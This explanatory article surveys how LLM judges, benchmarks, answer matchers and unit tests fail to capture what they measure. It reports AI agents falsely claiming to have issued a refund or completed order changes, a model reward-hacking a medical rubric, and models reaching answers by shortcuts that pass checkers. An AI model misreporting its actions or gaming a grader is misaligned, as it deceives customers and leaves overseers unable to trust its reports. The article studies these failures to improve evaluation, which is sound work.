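# The limits of LLM judges, benchmarks and rule-based checks as tests of AI outputs

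## How AI outputs are checked automatically

Automated evaluation uses programs to grade AI outputs, including answers, summaries, computer code, and actions such as booking a flight. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science with contributions from nine countries and the European Union, defines it as evaluation in which no person directly judges whether each item is correct. People still choose the tasks and write the grading rules.

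People mostly use three tools to check AI outputs automatically. A rule-based check is a deterministic program that accepts or rejects an output. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, usually a rule-based check or an LLM judge.

Some companies now handle customer service with agents, which are LLMs that can look up and change records as well as talk. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of any refund. Suppose the airline wants to catch cases like this without having staff read every conversation.

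### Rule-based checks

The cheapest check is a rule about the agent's message. A short program passes any message that contains both a dollar amount and a word such as "refund", so it passes the $686 message.

Checks on mathematical answers are more elaborate, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, breaks them into steps. The program extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (by removing formatting, for instance), and compares it with a reference answer, which the evaluator assumes to be correct. The comparison can use text matching, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra, and the choice can change the result. A program that matches text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, while one that first converts both to numbers will treat them as equal.

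Other rule-based checks run the output. For code, unit tests call the new code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made from real bug reports, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

With an agent, the natural thing to test is whatever it was supposed to change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer-service test around that idea, with a made-up shop, a made-up airline and an LLM playing the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office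 chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The score is

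r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent must get both the database and the figures right.

This works only if each task has a single correct final state, and most of the effort goes into making sure that it does. Yao and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the customer's instructions, ran each shop task more than 40 times, and inspected the tasks that agents rarely or never solved. Once the instructions are precise enough, the test is fast and objective. A test like this would immediately catch the missing $686 refund.

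### LLM judges

An airline also cares about things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly. For these it can use an LLM judge. Someone writes a prompt containing grading instructions, the output to grade, and any background material. The model then generates a verdict, often with a short explanation. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the standard setup as

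ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. In this setup x and C are all the evidence there is. A judge that receives only the transcript of the refund conversation has no way to open the database. (Some newer judges can use tools to look things up before deciding.)

The usual formats for LLM judges come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which is useful for tasks such as mathematics problems. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, from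 45 pairs for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores are more likely to shift when the evaluator switches judge models.

Evaluators often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one. In an example from Anthropic, the judge checks whether a support agent handling a frustrated customer's refund showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. The example also includes a database test that the refund's status is "processed", since the rubric doesn't cover that. Anthropic advises grading each dimension with a separate judge and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

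### Benchmarks

A benchmark has tasks, a scorer, and a way to combine the scores. The original τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each scored 0 or 1, and the headline number is the average. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, got about 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Models have improved a lot since then. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight newer model families on the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), and about 82% succeeded. *τ²-Bench* splits its criteria into separate categories: the state of the database, the information the agent conveyed, the actions it took, and plain-language statements about what should have happened.

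How to combine the scores is a real choice, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trial runs of a task, they estimate pass^k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, and then average over tasks. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. GPT-4o's 61% on the shop tasks dropped to roughly 25% when the requirement was eight successes out of eight. A programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works may reasonably care about pass@k. An airline that handles thousands of refunds should care much more about pass^k.

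### What the verdicts are used for

The most visible use of automated checks is comparing models, on public leaderboards or inside a company deciding which one to buy. Developers also use them to decide whether a new version is fit to release. Anthropic describes regression suites, which are sets of tasks that an agent already handles nearly 100% of the time. The developer reruns them after each change, and a drop in the score means something has probably broken.

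After a system is released, LLM judges can monitor its live conversations. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of data from business agents and repeated audits of the judges against human labels. For one agent, the judge alone was right about task completion 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and reviewers working with the judge 82.1%. The study gives no confidence intervals, so this ranking is suggestive at best, but human reviewers make many mistakes too.

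Developers also use the results of these checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek-R1 made popular, a model generates several responses to the same prompt and a check scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that this amplifies whatever the check accepts, including responses it accepts by mistake. Developers similarly use LLM judges to score responses during training, and to filter the AI-generated text on which they train later models.

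### Why automation took over

For a long time, the standard way to evaluate language systems was to ask people. That is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. Researchers in translation and summarisation therefore turned to metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an output's wording overlaps with a reference text. These metrics are cheap and reproducible, but they don't help much with a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", where two excellent answers may share hardly any phrases.

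Zheng and colleagues observed that people strongly preferred chatbots to the base models they were built on, even though the two scored almost the same on standard benchmarks of the time. They wanted a cheap way to measure these preferences, so they tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's preferences between AI answers with people's. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions covering writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and other areas. GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six models, and the labellers cast around 3,000 votes. The study also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and choose the better response. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often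 as people agreed with each other.

People have since relied heavily on that number. "Agreement" here is the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type gives the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 and the human experts agreed 85% of the time, against 81% between two experts. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Leaving out ties removes more than a third of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers (LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position). The figures are not corrected for chance, and random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

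The study gave good evidence that GPT-4 could replace a human rater in judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This useful result helps explain why the method spread. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single measure of preference combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. Also, none of the MT-Bench questions came with a database that could show, for example, whether a refund existed.

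In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in live or pilot use and found that 74% still relied primarily on human evaluation, with LLM judges and other methods as a supplement. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the share may have changed since 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

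### One refund, four questions

The airline now has several ways to check on its agent, and a pass means something different in each case.

| Check | Evidence | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | The agent's message | The message mentions a refund and an amount |
| LLM judge | The transcript | The judge rates the conversation as a well-handled refund |
| Database test | The airline's records | The records contain the right refund |
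| The customer's card statement | The card account | The money arrived |

Satisfaction ratings and database tests can easily disagree. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer asks for all pending t-shirt orders to be changed to purple, size small. The agent reports that it has made the changes, and the customer leaves satisfied. Two automated satisfaction ratings were 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave 5.5. The agent scored zero on the database test because it had left one of the orders unchanged.

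A database test can also miss failures. The airline's records may read "processed" even though the card company rejects the payment. Yao and colleagues note that full marks on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could, for example, issue a return without first getting the confirmation the shop's policy requires.

The target quality is what the evaluator wants to know about an output, in this case whether the customer gets the money that the airline owes. The criterion is the condition, fixed in advance, that a check tests instead. A false acceptance (or false positive) occurs when a check passes an output that lacks the target quality, as the format rule does with the $686 message. A false rejection (or false negative) occurs when a check fails an output that has the target quality. For example, if the agent has sent the money and writes "we've sent $686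 back to your card", a rule that requires the word "refund" will still fail the message. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that fail.

Both rates depend on which quality the evaluator wants to test. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct mathematical answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting it is a false acceptance if the evaluator wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

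Reliability is how consistently a check gives the same verdict when repeated, and validity is how well that verdict supports the conclusion people draw from it. The format rule is perfectly reliable, so it will pass the $686 message every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) similarly point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always preferred the first answer it received would get a perfect score for repeatability.

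Two types of validity come up often, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates them with the International Mathematical Olympiad. Construct validity concerns whether solving Olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning and nothing else. External validity concerns whether success carries over to other settings, such as textbook linear algebra problems. For the airline, construct validity depends on whether a refund record is a good stand-in for a resolved complaint, and external validity depends on whether an agent that handles τ-bench's 500 invented users and 300 invented flights will also handle real passengers.

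## Why a criterion fixed in advance can miss the quality it stands for

A refund record in the airline's database usually means that the customer received the money, but not always. The case for caution about checks like this has four steps:

1. A check applies a criterion, which is not the target quality itself.
2. Someone wrote the criterion before seeing the outputs under test.
3. The criterion therefore covers only the qualities and failures that its author foresaw and could put into words.
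4. So a pass supports a claim about the target quality only when further evidence links the two.

The criterion in a rule-based check is clearly different from the quality it stands for. LLM judges are a partial exception, because an evaluator can ask one which of two answers is better without specifying a criterion. The judge then relies on whatever sense of quality it acquired in training, which avoids the narrowness of a written criterion. But because nobody has defined what a win means, the evaluator has an even greater need for evidence that the judge's choices reflect the intended quality.

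People sometimes look at outputs before they fix a criterion. The task instructions in τ-bench, for example, were rewritten after test runs in which agents failed, and other careful evaluators do similar things. But they can only look at a sample of outputs from the systems available at the time. The check may then run on thousands of outputs that nobody has read, often from newer systems.

How much the authors of criteria fail to foresee is an empirical question, and a small study from 2024 gives some idea.

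### Criteria change when people read outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool in which an LLM suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. The user grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners who build LLM products tried it on the simple task of extracting entity names from 100 tweets.

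In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers use the term "criteria drift" for the way people work out the criteria they need for grading outputs by grading them.

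Participants never put some of their criteria into words. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that the tool should ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only one of them.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before people have judged outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in sessions of about an hour, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with a larger group of human graders. But eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria an LLM had written from the prompt alone matched what they wanted. So it seems that people can foresee a lot of what matters, but not all of it.

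*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates looking at outputs before writing a rubric. In its illustration, a user asks for a Total column in a sales workbook and wants the other sheets to stay the same. A sensible-looking rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right, and that no other sheet has changed. One AI attempt writes a SUM formula in each row, while another calculates the same totals and pastes them in as plain numbers. Both satisfy the rubric, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits a monthly figure. Comparing the two attempts makes this problem obvious, even though it is easy to miss when reading the rubric alone.

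One experiment compared two kinds of rubric on 259 spreadsheet tasks, with the same LLM judge applying both. A model wrote the first kind from the task and the source workbook alone. The RubricCraft system built the second with the help of a real attempt and a reference solution. Three recent models produced 312 wrong outputs, meaning that fewer than 80% of the target cells matched the reference. The judge passed 42.6% of these using the first kind of rubric and 29.5% using the second.

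This fits the idea that criteria written without seeing outputs are too lenient, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of reading outputs, because RubricCraft also had the reference solution and a more carefully designed prompt. Revising a rubric after a single attempt left the grading unchanged. Revisions based on attempts from three model families looked more useful. AI reviewers rated 11 of 19 as improvements, four as neutral and four as regressions. In one kind of regression, the revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Reading outputs can therefore also lower the standard towards what the models produce, which may be what happened with the proper nouns.

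### What a benchmark score is evidence for

Benchmark authors have to choose tasks as well as criteria, so there are more ways for the score to miss the quality it is claimed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark authors establish construct validity, which means that a score reflects the phenomenon they want to measure.

The idea comes from psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe a trait like personality directly, so they look for several kinds of indirect evidence that a test measures it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the trait, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of different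 traits.

Bean and colleagues used these ideas to review 445 LLM benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts then picked out the papers that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark and filled in a questionnaire about each one.

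About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. A contested concept can still be worth measuring, but a reader who sees a high harmlessness score needs to know which definition of harmlessness the benchmark used.

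A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set that could have been used, and the score is informative about the larger set only if the sample represents it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of performance on problems with large, awkward numbers. Around 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, though 55% deliberately chose at least some tasks to cover such a set. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

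Even with a perfect sample, a score is subject to chance, but only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a small benchmark of 200 independent tasks, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models do grade-school mathematics. It is weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these skills. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions, a problem known as contamination.

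The percentages in this review are rough because a single expert made the main judgements for most papers, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. A badly documented benchmark may still predict real performance well. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, but only 31% offered the most helpful kind, a comparison of their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

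### When competent raters disagree

For properties like toxicity or helpfulness, several verdicts may be reasonable, so there may be no single correct verdict for a criterion to match. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The rater may lack context, such as whether two people exchanging insults are friends, or the definition of the property may be incomplete.

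Evaluators usually deal with this by making each rater choose one verdict, treating the most common choice as correct, and measuring how often an LLM judge agrees with it. This loses information about how many raters would have accepted either verdict. Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the vote is 55 to 45 for "toxic". The vote would be the same for a second comment that 55 people firmly believe is toxic and 45 firmly believe isn't. But 70 people would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only 55 for the second, so a website that removes anything at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the first.

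Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters are forced to choose one verdict, nobody can recover the full set they would accept, unless the instructions tell them what to do when more than one applies. They also show that relying on forced choices can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task with eight LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. When they compared sets of acceptable verdicts instead, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, reports a worst loss of 31%.

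The human sets of acceptable verdicts, however, were simulated. The original datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what else people would have accepted. The results are better evidence of how wrong the usual method could go than of how wrong it typically goes. Still, one of their remedies, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it, takes very little effort.

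### Wrong criterion or wrong application

When a check passes a bad output, the criterion itself may be wrong (a specification error), or the check may have applied it incorrectly (a measurement error). A specification error remains even if the check applies the criterion perfectly.

For false acceptances, the split is exact. Let T be 1 if an output has the target quality, K be 1 if it meets the criterion, and V be 1 if the check passes it, with each of them 0 otherwise. Then

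P(V=1 | T=0) = P(V=1, K=1 | T=0) + P(V=1, K=0 | T=0)

The left-hand side is the false acceptance rate. The first term on the right comes from specification error, since these outputs meet the criterion but are still bad. The second term comes from measurement error. A perfectly accurate judge reduces the second term to zero but does not reduce the first. It can even increase the first term, because it passes every bad output that meets the written criteria, while a careless judge would sometimes fail one by mistake.

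Measurement errors can be large. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the MT-Bench paper with a similar name) took 1,000 medical conversations with rubrics and reversed the meaning of the criteria. A judge that follows its criteria should then reverse its verdict, but this happened in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain these results.

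Specification error is harder to observe, because someone has to judge the outputs without the criterion. Gupta and Joshi point to an experiment that did this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and an LLM judge decided which criteria a response met. The reward was

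R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 if not.

To separate the two kinds of error, Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training with judges of different quality and compared their verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The stronger training judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of individual criteria, so measurement error was fairly small. The panel then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. Its judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

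Ratings on a 7-point scale help explain the reversal. The trained model's responses were more complete (up 1.07 points) but less factually correct (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91). About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. The model learned to write long answers that mentioned more of the listed items.

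This is good evidence that a better judge doesn't repair a bad rubric, but it has limits. The judges without rubrics were still LLMs, and no doctor decided which answers were better overall. The researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria. They trained only once in each setting, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis on content and the decline in quality is a correlation. Judge quality mattered too, since overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weaker training judge.

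The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, kept rising throughout the run with the stronger judge. This may not be independent evidence that the model had improved. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also given for the presence of content, so the two sets of rubrics may miss the same flaws.

### Right answers from shortcuts

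A criterion can also be too narrow when there is a single correct answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how models reach correct answers to science and mathematics problems. One problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and concludes that the primes must be close to it. It then tests the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplies runs of primes together until one product matches. An answer checker gives this correct answer full marks.

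Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the solution is arguably sound. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if the product matches, no other answer is possible. The pass is a false acceptance only if the target quality is skill at number theory.

Other cases are less debatable, such as when a model infers a general formula from a few examples, or guesses an answer and checks it against only some of the conditions. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere, for instance when a model tests every possible root of an equation and shows that it has covered them all. Ren and colleagues therefore classify a solution by whether the shortcut replaces the step that the problem is meant to test.

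One study found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. On the harder problems, the share of answers counted as correct that were reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

A panel of LLMs produced these figures, and it agreed with human experts on only about 75% of solutions. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because, on the solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. The rate might not be a lower bound for a model that rarely takes shortcuts, since the panel has fewer shortcuts to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any one model's rate.

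An experiment with three of the stronger models supports the pattern. Under the strictest instructions, which told them to derive the answer properly or give up, the models' accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they gave up on 22.5% of the problems. About 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost had come from shortcuts and the other 3.4 from properly derived answers, so the instructions also suppressed some real ability.

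### When an incomplete criterion is good enough

A criterion can leave a lot out and still predict the target quality very well. If the card company rejects one refund in a thousand, the airline's database record doesn't show those rejections, but it is still an excellent predictor of whether a refund goes through. Almost any useful measurement leaves something out, so pointing this out about a check isn't much of a criticism.

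Some of the evidence above supports this reply. In the spreadsheet experiment, outputs with a larger share of correct cells passed more often, even under the rubric written from the task alone. For the 11 models that Ren and colleagues tested, the ranking by plain accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with the ranking by share of answers that were both correct and properly derived. The bottom six models are in the same order in both rankings, but among the top five, GPT-5.5 drops from first to third and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. Checking final answers was good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose among the best, which is often what a buyer wants to do.

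Showing that a criterion predicts the target requires measuring the target separately on a sample of outputs. The airline could pick 300 refunds at random from those that passed the database test and ask the card company whether each one arrived. If all 300 did, the airline could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its passes were false, because if 1% were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false passes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would also need to check some of the failures to find out how often the test rejects good work.

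The sample also has to resemble the outputs the check will later be used on. If final answers were tested as a check on textbook problems, where shortcuts are rare, they would seem far more reliable than they are on competition problems. Similarly, the medical rubrics may have ranked ordinary responses quite well before a model was trained against them, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

The most convincing way to test a criterion is to compare it with results in actual use. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, describes a study in which criteria related to users' trust predicted real-world conversion rates, while criteria for technical capability did not.

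## What rule-based checks wrongly reject and wrongly accept

A rule-based check gives the same output the same verdict every time, but it can reject correct outputs and accept bad ones. A program that compares an answer with a single reference answer mostly makes false rejections, because there are many ways to write a correct answer and the programmer has allowed for only some of them. False acceptances are more common when a program tests only a few properties of an output, because a bad output can have those properties too. Unit tests for code make both kinds of mistake.

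### Answer matchers

An answer matcher can go wrong at extraction, normalisation or comparison. If a model doesn't put its final answer in a box, which is the usual way to mark it, some programs find nothing to extract and fail the response. Normalisation removes things that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, but it leaves "1/2" as it is. A text comparison will then reject "1/2" when the reference is "0.5", while a symbolic algebra program will subtract one from the other, get zero, and accept the answer.

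A matcher's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Its false rejection rate is one minus its recall.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of error in three widely used rule-based matchers. They generated answers to questions from four mathematics datasets with an open reasoning model, then used GPT-4o to judge which answers agreed with the reference. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. The matchers' precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall (the share of correct answers that were accepted) was 0.86 for a matcher that mainly compares text and up to 0.93 for those that can parse mathematical notation. One wrongly rejected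 answer gave an angle as 45° when the reference was π/4.

Recall was much worse on general science questions, from subjects such as physics and finance. The three matchers accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers, though precision was still at least 0.98. A model that got 80% of these questions right would therefore score between 28% and 46%, depending on the matcher. The ranking of models could also change if matchers reject a larger share of correct answers from some models than from others. Huang and colleagues found that recall in mathematics was lower for stronger reasoning models than for weaker ones, partly because the stronger models solve harder problems with more complicated answers, so a matcher can hide some of the stronger models' progress.

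*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, in which a model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Two LLMs re-marked 226,000 answers that a common matcher had rejected, and both judged 87,000 of them correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected answers, not of all answers. The most common cause of these disagreements was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

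This 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The matcher rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers. The model produced about a million answers, so if most of the others passed, that share is something like 10%, close to what Huang and colleagues found. Xu, Li and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 cases by hand and disagreed with only one, but this doesn't show how many correct answers the two LLMs missed.

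Small changes to a matcher's configuration can greatly affect how many correct answers it rejects. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection was certainly a mistake. Four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were settings of the same program, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Many of the failures came from trivial differences. Both settings accepted the code for ½ but rejected the same code with a full stop after it, and spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the default setting.

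Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as Xin's program did, so 53.8% doesn't estimate how often a matcher accepts a model's correct answers. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four figures cover somewhat different sets of answers. Still, the result means a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers almost never report.

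Answer matchers do sometimes accept wrong answers, usually because a programmer has made the comparison too generous. One of the configurations that Xin tested accepts an answer a in place of a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

Allowing an error of 0.01% of the reference answer is sensible for rounded decimals, but it also means the program accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. When Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it accepted none of them for references below 10,000 and all of them for references of 10,000 or more. The average false acceptance rate of 16% hides this pattern.

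Errors in answer extraction can also make a check accept wrong responses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested a deliberately faulty matcher that took the first number anywhere in a response, and it accepted 83% of a set of wrong responses. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison then reduced it to zero. Math-Verify, which had no deliberate faults, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the correct number appeared in the text but the model hadn't marked it as the final answer.

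Ray did the same with tool calls, the structured commands an agent sends to do something like book a meeting. A check that only looked for the required fields accepted 87% of the wrong calls. Adding a test of the tool's name brought this down to 75%, and testing the values in the fields brought it down to 37%. These percentages show how much a check misses when it tests the form of a command and ignores its content. They don't predict how often a real agent's mistakes would pass, because Ray wrote these calls to get past faulty checks.

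### How unit tests reject correct code

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the developers submitted their solution and tests for it in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. A model sees the bug report and the old code but not the tests. Its solution must pass all the tests, both for the bug and for the rest of the code.

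The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix and had no reason to make sure the tests would also accept somebody else's.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the tasks where this mattered. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many bad tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

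In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. According to the bug report, pylint's diagrams should show a variable's type when the programmer has declared it. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the bug report never mentions. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, its solution fails with an import error before any test checks the diagrams.

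In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the task didn't ask for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate bugs. The task description covers only one of them, in which a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic leaves out the root zero. The tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

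These are specification errors, since the computer ran the tests as written. The 45° angle is different because the criterion (equivalence to the reference) was fine but the program applied it badly.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The 362 unaudited tasks may include more flawed ones, but probably at a much lower rate, since o3 could reliably pass their tests.

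If nobody could fairly solve those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was very little left for the benchmark to measure. (GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, partly because models had seen some of the benchmark in training.)

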